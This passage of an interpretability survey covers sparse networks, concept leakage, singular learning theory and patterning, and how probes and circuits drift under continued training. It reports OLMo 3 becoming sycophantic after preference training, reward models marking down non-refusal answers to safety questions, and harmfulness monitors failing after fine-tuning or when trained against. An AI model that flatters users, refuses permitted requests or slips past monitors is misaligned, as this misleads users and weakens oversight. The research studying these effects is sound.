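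The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from the MLP layers. The models at 15 and 0.4 per cent differ in much more than sparsity, including their training data. Drori's two models, at 9.6 and 1.5 per cent, are a fairer comparison because they share an architecture and a training corpus. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

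Some of the successes are quite detailed. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method gave each weight its own rule, and several of these rules matched numbers with a particular count of digits.

A rule of this kind specifies when a weight matters, but not what it does then. Reliable rules also cover only 15 per cent of the working weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation if the zeros are included. But by this standard, a model with 99 per cent of its weights at zero would score at least 99 per cent before anyone had explained a working weight. The comparison may also be a little unfair to dense models, in which hardly any single weight has much effect and computations might be easier to describe in terms of directions that combine many weights.

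### Who would pay for it?

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the extra computing comes from hardware, because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

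In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, lead researcher Leo Gao calls having to train a special model "a terrible cost" that the team accepted in return for very clean circuits. It is also still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The team therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, connecting the two before every attention and MLP layer with a bridge that translates activations in both directions. Part of the training loss measured how well the pair predicted text when the computation began in one model and finished in the other. If this works, a researcher can find a readable unit in the sparse model, change it, and transfer the change to the dense one.

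In one trial, Gao and colleagues altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second trial, they altered a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's output shifted as expected, but less strongly. These are encouraging early results for two simple behaviours in a four-layer model. To limit the computation needed for a large model, the researchers suggest bridging it only on a narrow and important range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. A safety team that did so would still need to show that the sparse model worked like the dense one on that range, and did not merely produce matching outputs.

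### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Another option is to keep the weights dense but allow only a few neurons to be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can pass on a signal for a given token. Softmax linear units only weaken the less active neurons, but this model sets their output to exactly zero, so layer normalisation has nothing to enlarge.

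Korznikov and colleagues had a language model label 100 neurons and tested the labels by detection scoring, where guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. Untrained networks can also get high label scores, and the researchers did not report an untrained control. But they also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95 per cent of the original probability of the model's answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

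They also trained a narrower dense layer to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This directly demonstrates, in a model that handles real sentences, how compressing a readable layer into fewer neurons makes them unreadable.

### Making a network name its concepts

Sparsity makes the parts of a network fewer or simpler, but people still have to work out what they mean. The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of concepts in advance and label the training examples with them. The network predicts a score for each concept and then has to predict its answer from those scores. A reader can see which concepts an answer depended on and correct any score the network got wrong.

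The score a network gives a concept can contain information about more than that concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls this leakage and considers it the most fundamental drawback of training a network on labelled concepts.

Suppose a network has to tell ravens from crows, in equal numbers, and its only concept is "black feathers". Both birds are black, so knowing whether a bird has black feathers can't raise accuracy above 50 per cent. But the network learns to give ravens a score of 0.99 and crows a score of 0.97. Both scores round to yes, so its concept predictions are perfectly accurate. The second stage can then identify every bird correctly by answering "raven" whenever the score is above 0.98, although the stated reason for every answer is that the bird is black.

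*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model beats the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy with true concepts, 0)

In the example, that is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Someone who sees a crow with a score of 0.97 might change it to 1 because the bird is certainly black, and the model would then misclassify it as a raven.

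One remedy is to round the scores before using them, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as a hard bottleneck. In the example, both birds now score 1 and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. The designers could get it back honestly by adding a concept for the shape of the tail, which is wedge-shaped in ravens. The cost of a bottleneck thus depends on how good the list is. (Rounding isn't a complete cure, since a network can still pass on information by getting a concept wrong in a systematic way.)

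Some designs try to recover the lost accuracy by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. The lists leave more room for information unrelated to the concept, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck* suggests that such models may be less interpretable than standard ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. The excess was 0.052 for a standard model and 0.098 for one that used lists, though each figure comes from a single training run.

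An energy-based model, which scores how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together, had an excess of only 0.002. According to *Measuring What Matters*, the excess is this low because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts, so nothing leaks through them. A reader who trusted the concepts as an explanation of the answer would be badly misled, although the survey lists this design among the remedies for leakage.

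Choosing a list of concepts is much harder for language models. A bird classifier needs concepts for birds, but almost anything in a passage can affect its next word. A language model restricted to a few thousand named concepts would have to ignore everything else or hide it in the concept scores. Designers can add an unlabelled side channel to carry the remaining information, which should help keep the model fluent. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models with such a channel can become substantially worse at their task when restricted to the bottleneck alone. But the more a model relies on the channel, the less its named concepts explain. A good test of such a language model would be to shut off the side channel and see how its writing changes.

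### Must a readable model be a worse one?

The best sparse network of a given shape can't fit its training data better than the best dense one, and usually fits it worse, because every sparse network is also a dense network in which most weights happen to be zero. Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Superposition would explain why, since sparse weights make it harder for features to share neurons.

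The argument is about the best possible networks, which gradient descent doesn't always find. A moderate constraint can be harmless or even useful. Sheng and Fu's proof-writing models were slightly more accurate on average with three quarters of their weights at zero than with none. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and others, who trained existing language models further so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and the attribution graphs became easier to analyse. Much of the original attention may have been unnecessary.

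The argument also assumes a fixed size, and designers can make a network bigger. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and different limits on active neurons, and found that the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the model and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. Compared with a dense model the price is higher. The dense model that matched their main model's loss had an eighth as many MLP neurons. Still, an eightfold increase in neurons, only a few of which are active at once, is a far smaller price than 100 to 1,000 times the computing power. It is unclear whether the formula would hold for a large model trained on something harder than children's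 stories.

Ordinary models may also be more readable than people have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they use those neurons to trace circuits. If they are right, some of the benefit of special training may be available without it. However, sparse descriptions can be hard to understand, and the dense neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison were much harder to label than the sparse ones.

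On this evidence, a readable model of a given size will usually be somewhat less capable, though the loss can be small if the constraint is mild or the designers can use a larger model. The constraint that gives the cleanest circuits takes far too much compute for a frontier model. Nobody has yet shown that constraints needing less compute make a large model readable enough to predict its failures, as researchers did with the bracket circuit in a small model. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do some complicated things in ways that have no simple description, which extra width would not change.

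## Can data and objectives select what a network learns internally?

Without changing a network's design, researchers can also change its training examples or add a term to its loss, in the hope that the network will learn a different mechanism for the same task. To choose the mechanism deliberately, they need to predict which one a set of examples will lead to. The most developed attempt at such predictions comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many weight settings compute the same function.

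### How tightly the data pin down a solution

The six-weight network is a model of this kind. Doubling both of unit A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged, and the same is true for unit B. The data can therefore determine only four independent combinations of the six weights.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. (It has nothing to do with the λ that sets the penalty in a sparse autoencoder.) Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it by looking at all the weight settings near a trained solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as

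V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

so halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds one half to λ, and a direction in which the weights can move freely adds nothing. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, note that a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds a quarter. If the data pinned down all six weights of the toy network, λ would be 3, and halving ε would leave an eighth of the volume. With four pinned combinations λ is 2, and a quarter is left.

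The coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose the first number in every training pair is larger than the second by at least 1. Then unit B never switches on, so small changes to its three weights don't affect the output on these pairs, and λ falls to 1 even though the network is unchanged.

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights, take many small steps of gradient descent with random noise added, and record how far the loss rises on average:

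estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the samples can spread. Noise raises the average loss only along directions that the loss constrains. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that researchers have made such estimates for large networks, and that changes in λ during training correspond to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour.

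### Odds of a million to one

Singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data. The probability of a whole neighbourhood of settings is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy. Leaving out smaller terms,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example at the best point in the neighbourhood. A neighbourhood does well if it fits the data (low L) or if it contains many settings that fit almost equally well (low λ).

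If two solutions have exactly the same loss but their learning coefficients differ by 1, their free energies differ by log n, where n is the number of training examples. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient are therefore n to 1, or about a million to one with a million examples. That solution is simpler only in the sense that its weights can vary more without raising the loss much.

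A small difference in loss can cancel the simpler solution's advantage. With ten thousand examples, the simpler solution keeps its advantage if its loss is at most about 0.0009 higher per example. With a million examples, that margin shrinks to about 0.000014. As the data grow, the learner can therefore switch from a simple solution to a more complicated one with slightly lower loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning in general as this kind of selection between competing "internal models".

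Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient descent follows one path from a random starting point and never compares all the possible solutions. Wang and Murfet assume that it still tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. They cite some theoretical and experimental support for this assumption but call it a hypothesis, not a theorem. One proposal for connecting the two processes is to treat the neighbourhood of the network's current weights as a small Bayesian model. This lets researchers measure λ at any checkpoint, but it doesn't show that training will move towards neighbourhoods with lower free energy.

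### From reading structure to writing it

If the data affect which solution training finds, it would help to know how much each example contributes. A susceptibility measures this. The researchers choose an observable φ, which is any number they can calculate from the weights, such as how much the loss varies when only one attention head changes. They sample many settings near the trained weights and calculate

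χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on one example, L is the average loss on all the data, and Cov is the covariance, which shows whether two quantities rise and fall together.

Suppose there are two sampled settings. In the first, φ is 3 and the example's loss is 0.1 below the average loss. In the second, φ is 1 and the example's loss is 0.1 above it. The covariance is −0.1, so χ is 0.1. Giving the example more weight would make the first setting more probable, because it has the lower loss on that example, and the expected value of φ would rise. The researchers can predict this rise without retraining.

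Susceptibilities were at first a tool for reading networks. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated them for each of the 16 attention heads in a language model with 3 million weights and plotted tokens with similar values close together. The induction circuit (which continues repeated phrases) showed up in the plot as it formed. An unfamiliar cluster of space characters also appeared, arranged by how many spaces came before each one.

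Wang and Murfet's method, patterning, runs the calculation backwards. Let dh be a list of small changes to the data and dμ the resulting changes in the expected observables. Susceptibilities form a matrix that links the two:

dμ = χ dh

To get a desired dμ, the method calculates

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the target, or come as close to it as possible.

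Suppose there are two structures and two kinds of data, and

χ = [2, 0; 0, 0.5]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The first kind of data affects only the first structure, with strength 2, and the second affects only the second structure, with strength 0.5. Raising the first observable by 1 takes a change of 1/2 = 0.5 in the first kind of data. Raising the second by 1 takes 1/0.5 = 2 in the other kind, which is four times as much. If the 0.5 were zero, no change in the data would work. Weakly coupled structures are also where the method is least trustworthy, because the equation holds only for small changes and these structures need large ones.

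### Growing a circuit and choosing an algorithm

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the induction circuit, in the same type of 3-million-weight model. The second-strongest pattern in the model's susceptibility matrix linked the circuit to tokens that complete a repeated phrase. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by zero, one, two or four, and trained four new models with each multiplier.

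With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed sooner and matched repeated phrases more strongly. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of four often had three. The zero weight had side effects, including changes in how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

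The experiment is a useful check that susceptibilities pick out the right data, and it shows that the data can control when a known mechanism develops and how strongly. It isn't surprising that a model doesn't learn to continue repeated phrases when it gets no credit for doing so, and someone who already knew what induction heads do could have chosen similar tokens by hand. The experiment does not show that the resulting models are easier to interpret, and a model with three induction heads may even take longer to analyse than a model with one.

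The other experiment tested which of two algorithms a model learns. Small transformers had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "())(". A model could therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting (Nested) or by only counting brackets (Equal-Count). The researchers then tested the models on the omitted strings. A model scores near 1 if it uses Nested, which rejects these strings, and near 0 if it uses Equal-Count, which accepts them.

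Susceptibilities identified two types of string that affected the two solutions differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them, as in "))())(". Both algorithms reject both types, so the labels give no hint about which algorithm is right. Wang and Murfet added more strings of one type or the other, measured λ for 15 existing models on each dataset, and trained 100 new models on each:

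| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean score on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count, even though every added string had the same label under both algorithms. Counting is the less desirable outcome because it is a shortcut. More "almost equal" strings made nesting more common, but the mean score only reached about a half, and λ didn't change as the researchers had planned. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for the linear equation.

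The results on the original data also raise a question about the theory, because most models trained on those data counted while some checked the nesting. A million-to-one preference for one solution would make such a mixture very unlikely. Either the two solutions have similar coefficients on those data, or gradient descent follows the Bayesian preference only loosely.

### Does a selected mechanism become easier to read?

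In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks which of the many algorithms that fit the training data training will select, and invites mathematicians to design training methods that learn the same task in a more legible way. Knowing which algorithm training selects would not settle how to make a network more legible. The bracket experiment shows that training selects among algorithms, but Wang and Murfet inferred the algorithm from the models' answers, not their weights. A network that checks nesting could do so through a tidy bracket counter or through dozens of overlapping features.

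The local learning coefficient (λ) can't in general distinguish a readable representation from a scrambled one. For example, one network might have a layer that holds p for plural words and f for French ones, while a scrambled version holds p + f and p − f. The two networks compute the same function, and every small change to the weights of one has a matching change in the other with the same effect on the loss. They therefore have the same λ, although the first is much easier to read. Much of the freedom that lowers λ is freedom to rearrange a computation without changing its result, and some of those arrangements are unreadable.

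Selection could still help an analyst who knows what to expect. If training reliably produced Nested, the analyst could start by testing that description, which is easier than starting with nothing. In principle, researchers could also choose an observable that measures readability, such as the size of a circuit, and look for data that improve it. This would take a lot of compute, since they would need to calculate the observable for every sampled setting of the weights.

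### From millions of weights to billions

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use its scores to train language models. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, partly because people chose the longer answer somewhat more often in the training data.

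The researchers used a benchmark, RM-Bench, that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. They asked for weights on the 74,508 training pairs that would raise the model's loss where style pointed to the correct answer, and lower it where style pointed to the wrong one. After retraining, averaged over five runs, the model's accuracy was:

| Which answer is longer or more formatted | Ordinary training | Patterned training |
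|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The model became much less sensitive to style, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same. The same weights on the training pairs also worked for models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly for a model from a different family. Weighting the pairs by length alone did far worse.

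The one bad side effect was lower accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. When the correct answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation.

This is good evidence that patterning can change the behaviour of a fairly large model. But the researchers set the target with the same benchmark they used for the main result. Accuracy fell slightly on a second benchmark, which they had also consulted when choosing their settings. They also used benchmark losses as the observables, not circuits. The results suggest that the new model relies less on style, but nobody examined how it scores an answer. The work did make the effect of the training data more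 legible, since a person could trace a fault to particular pairs.

Ji and colleagues tested a different part of the theory in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, without changing its data. They asked whether the shape of the loss around a component's weights reveals how much the component matters, which would let researchers watch a mechanism form without first finding it. The model's task was to supply the right closing bracket. They used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components, then measured all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLP layers at 154 checkpoints.

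One measure was how steeply the loss rises, on average, when a component's weights move. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this steepness tracked changes in the effect of removing the component, with a median correlation of 0.51 after the researchers allowed for overall progress in training. However, most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, since comparing a component's steepness with the model's typical removal effect gave 0.50.

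A second measure, closer to λ, counted the directions that the data constrain. It was more specific to individual components but did poorly on the circuit. Changes in the count correlated with changes in removal effects at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component often becomes more important by doing more along directions that the data already constrain, so the count hardly changes.

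At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. The usual sampling method also moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed, so it wasn't measuring the immediate neighbourhood of the trained model. Patterning relies on the same kind of sampling, so its estimates for large models deserve a similar check.

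These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor a large model by its learning coefficient alone, because they show that a measure of loss geometry can rise and fall with a mechanism without being specific to it. They don't refute patterning, because Ji and colleagues did not try to steer training. Ji and colleagues also did not test whether training data can be used to select a particular circuit in a billion-weight model, or whether a circuit can be made more readable.

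### Penalising a concept by name

Changing the loss is more direct when researchers already know what they don't want. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire add a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

total loss = task loss + strength × penalty

An expression penalty discourages a concept from appearing in a model's outputs or activations, whereas a reliance penalty allows the model to represent the concept but discourages it from basing its answer on that concept. The difference matters for a model that should refuse harmful requests, because it has to recognise harm to refuse, and penalising that recognition would undermine its ability to refuse.

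In its simplest form, the reliance penalty is the average of

(slope of the output along v)²

where v is the direction that encodes the concept. The hypothetical résumé screener that outputs s − 0.5g, with g encoding gender, has a slope of −0.5 along g and a penalty of 0.25. Training can bring the penalty to zero by changing the −0.5 to 0, and g can stay in the activations.

Fel and colleagues tested reliance penalties on 2,066 pictures of birds. Every land bird had a land background and every water bird had a water background, so a network could label the training pictures perfectly from the background alone. The test pictures showed each bird on both backgrounds. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 per cent. With the penalties, applied to a fully trainable image model, it was between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

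The researchers found the background direction by picturing another 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference between the paired activations. This didn't require labelling the birds, but the researchers had to know that the background was the problem. In a version of the test with most of the network frozen, using the average difference gave about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 80 for the direction from an ordinary probe. The best direction for detecting a concept is apparently not always the best one for removing a model's reliance on it.

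In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to recognise a collapsed lung, but every patient in the training set with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. To find the unwanted concepts, a language model picked out sparse autoencoder features that seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 per cent, and training on balanced data gave 56.0 per cent. Some reliance penalties built from the chosen features matched or beat the balanced result. This method reduces the need to name every shortcut in advance, but it still depends on the autoencoder having found features that correspond to those shortcuts.

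The penalties can also help where filtering the data fails. Preference training made the language model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, meaning it more often abandoned an answer when a user objected. A language model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. The sycophancy probably increased because the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small, far less sycophantic one. OLMo 3 could learn the general difference between them even if no single pair made it obvious.

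Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model for letting a sycophancy direction influence its preference for one answer over the other. In the 7-billion-weight model, this kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and retained nearly all the other benefits of preference training. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Only one version of the penalty worked this well, and several versions that had worked on the bird pictures failed. Training against a detector can make that detector less reliable, so researchers need separate evidence that the behaviour has changed.

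In both the bird and sycophancy experiments, the penalties favored some solutions over others that did the task about equally well. We can infer from the bird results that changing the background should rarely change the classifier's answer. But the results don't explain how the classifier distinguishes a gull from a sparrow, or what determines when the language model keeps its answer.

Using pictures of English springer spaniels, Fel and colleagues trained the final stage of a classifier to use the dog's tongue when it was visible and its ears otherwise. Maps of the important image regions followed this rule, and covering parts of the pictures confirmed it. This comes closer to legibility because a person wrote a description of what the classifier should use, and the classifier came to match it. However, the description covers only the final stage. The rest of the network was already trained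 and stayed frozen, so how it recognises a tongue is as unclear as before.

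## What happens to an explanation when the model keeps learning?

Fel and colleagues' dog classifier stopped changing when they finished training it, so their description of how it used tongues and ears could stay true. But developers often keep training a model after people have started using it. That training may make an accurate explanation wrong within months, even if the model's answers look the same.

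Continual learning is training that continues throughout a model's deployment. A model can also use new information without being trained on it. If a user tells an assistant that she has moved to Lyon, the assistant can use this fact for the rest of the conversation because it is in the context, the text that the model receives as input. The software around the model can also save the fact in a file and insert it into later conversations, which is called external memory. In both cases, the weights and any circuits that researchers have found in them stay the same, although the new text may activate circuits that nobody has studied. The weights change only if the developer trains the model on the conversation.

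Most commercial language models in 2026 used context and external memory but kept their weights fixed between releases. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) still described updates throughout a model's lifetime as likely in the future. But the makers of the code editor Cursor reported in 2025 that they were retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions throughout the day, and companies that recommend videos or choose advertisements have been retraining their models frequently for much longer.

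Explanations can also go out of date when a developer trains a new model from an old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four base models, which have been trained on general text but not tuned further. Each had at least two successors within months.

### Why an explanation belongs to a checkpoint

An explanation of a network's internals describes one set of weights. In the six-weight network, "unit A subtracts the second number from the first" was exactly true before one step of gradient descent and only roughly true afterwards, when the two weights had become 1.075 and −0.97. Larger changes can make an explanation useless. The direction that encodes a concept may move, or a different attention head may start performing a function. Training may even replace the whole mechanism with another that gives the same answers.

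A moving direction is the easiest case to calculate. A probe scores an input by how far its activations reach along a fixed direction. Suppose that direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly well today, and that each update turns the model's own direction by 10 degrees. After a total turn of θ, the old probe captures a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups. (Tsatsos derives this rule for groups that form equal, round clouds, assuming that nothing else changes.)

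If every 10-degree turn is in the same plane, the angles add up to 60 degrees after six updates, and cos 60° = 0.5. But if each turn is into a dimension that the direction has not used before, each update multiplies the signal by cos 10°, or about 0.985, which leaves about 0.91 of it after six updates (0.985⁶).

| Updates | Signal left, same plane | Signal left, fresh dimension each time |
|---|---|---|
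| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 87% | 96% |
| 6 | 50% | 91% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% |
| 18 | −100% | 76% |

After 18 updates in the same plane, the probe gives harmless requests higher scores than harmful ones. If each update uses new dimensions instead, the probe takes about 45 updates to lose half its signal. How stale a probe is therefore depends on whether successive updates push in the same direction, as well as on their number and size. Updates presumably would push in the same direction if a developer kept training towards one goal.

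Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. If a probe starts at 0.92, losing half the separation lowers its AUC to 0.76, and losing 9 per cent lowers it to 0.90.

### Features that move after their meaning settles

Directions move during ordinary training. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They started each autoencoder from the previous one's weights so they could follow a numbered feature from checkpoint to checkpoint.

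Features for single words, such as "century", were present from the beginning, while those for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, mostly formed gradually. Some features also switched meanings, so a label from an early checkpoint could be wrong later.

More surprisingly, the directions of features kept moving after their meanings had settled, and fully stabilised only late in training. A feature's label could therefore remain correct while a probe trained when the label was assigned lost accuracy.

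Xu and colleagues retrained the autoencoder at every checkpoint, so some of the features' movement could come from the autoencoder rather than the model. They ran a check and concluded that the features' eventual convergence was a real property of the model. But that convergence is only weak evidence that features would settle under continual learning. Training schedules usually shrink the step size towards the end of a run, which would tend to reduce any movement, and a model that keeps learning may never reach that stage.

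### The same algorithm with different parts

Circuits can change in a similar way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the models had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

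The finished models do this in steps. Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining one. In the 160-million-weight model, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which promoted the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), faded near the end of training while a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

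To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected type of head. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that make the final choice. They found no dramatic shifts after the circuit formed in any model they tested with at least 160 million weights.

This suggests that an explanation lasts longer if it describes the algorithm instead of naming the parts. "The model finds the repeated name and copies the other one" stayed true after "this head in layer 4 copies the name" stopped being true. However, an engineer who wants to switch off the behaviour still needs to know which parts currently produce it. The tasks were simple, and Tigges and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first stage on general text. Fine-tuning changes the training data much more abruptly.

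An attention head's role sometimes changes during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, with function-vector heads, whose output encodes a task that the prompt demonstrates. For a prompt with pairs such as "hot, cold" and "up, down", the encoded task might be "give the opposite".

To find these heads, they averaged a head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task correctly. They then inserted this average while the model read a prompt whose example answers were in the wrong order:

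score = P(right answer with the average inserted) − P(right answer without it)

A high score means the head's output can supply the task when the examples don't.

Across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads, which encode tasks, appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but the final induction heads had never scored highly at encoding tasks.

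Yin and Steinhardt think induction may help the model develop the later mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and look less like induction heads only because their attention has become more varied. Against this second explanation, removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still badly damaged performance on tasks learned from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that weren't also strong function-vector heads did little more damage than removing random ones. Under either explanation, someone who labelled one of these heads at step 1,000 and never rechecked it would be wrong about what it does in the finished model.

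An ability can also appear and then vanish. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) by training small transformers on an artificial task they could solve either from examples in the context or by memorising answers in their weights. The models first learned to use the context, then stopped as training continued, even though the loss kept falling. This seems to be less common in ordinary pre-training, at least for simple skills. Tigges and colleagues saw only one marked decline, in the smallest Pythia model, which got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

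### Do probes and autoencoders survive fine-tuning?

Some probes still work very well after the model is fine-tuned. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using 450 prompts in which both groups contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is harmful, but "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from the same base, the latter by distillation.

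| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled model: turn, AUC | Chat model: turn, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, 0.875 | 33.6°, 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, 0.897 | 24.2°, 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, 0.903 | 17.4°, 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, 0.942 | 17.1°, 0.938 |

The direction turned by as much as 35 degrees, but the AUC hardly fell and often rose. One reason is that the harmful and harmless requests were slightly easier to separate in the successors. The old probes also kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86 per cent the cosine rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions the probe ignores, though he treats this as exploratory because it comes from only four models.

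Distillation turned the harmfulness direction about as much as it turned 38 others built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", so the turn wasn't specific to harmfulness.

A monitor can fail in practice even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures only the order of the scores and a monitor also needs a cut-off. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent when run on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent when run on the distilled models with the same cut-off.

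Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much worse results. Probes on small models fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The information was still there, since a map that rotated, stretched and shifted the new activations to match the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the change was more than a rotation. It is unclear why these probes failed when Tsatsos's survived. The two studies used different models, concepts and kinds of training.

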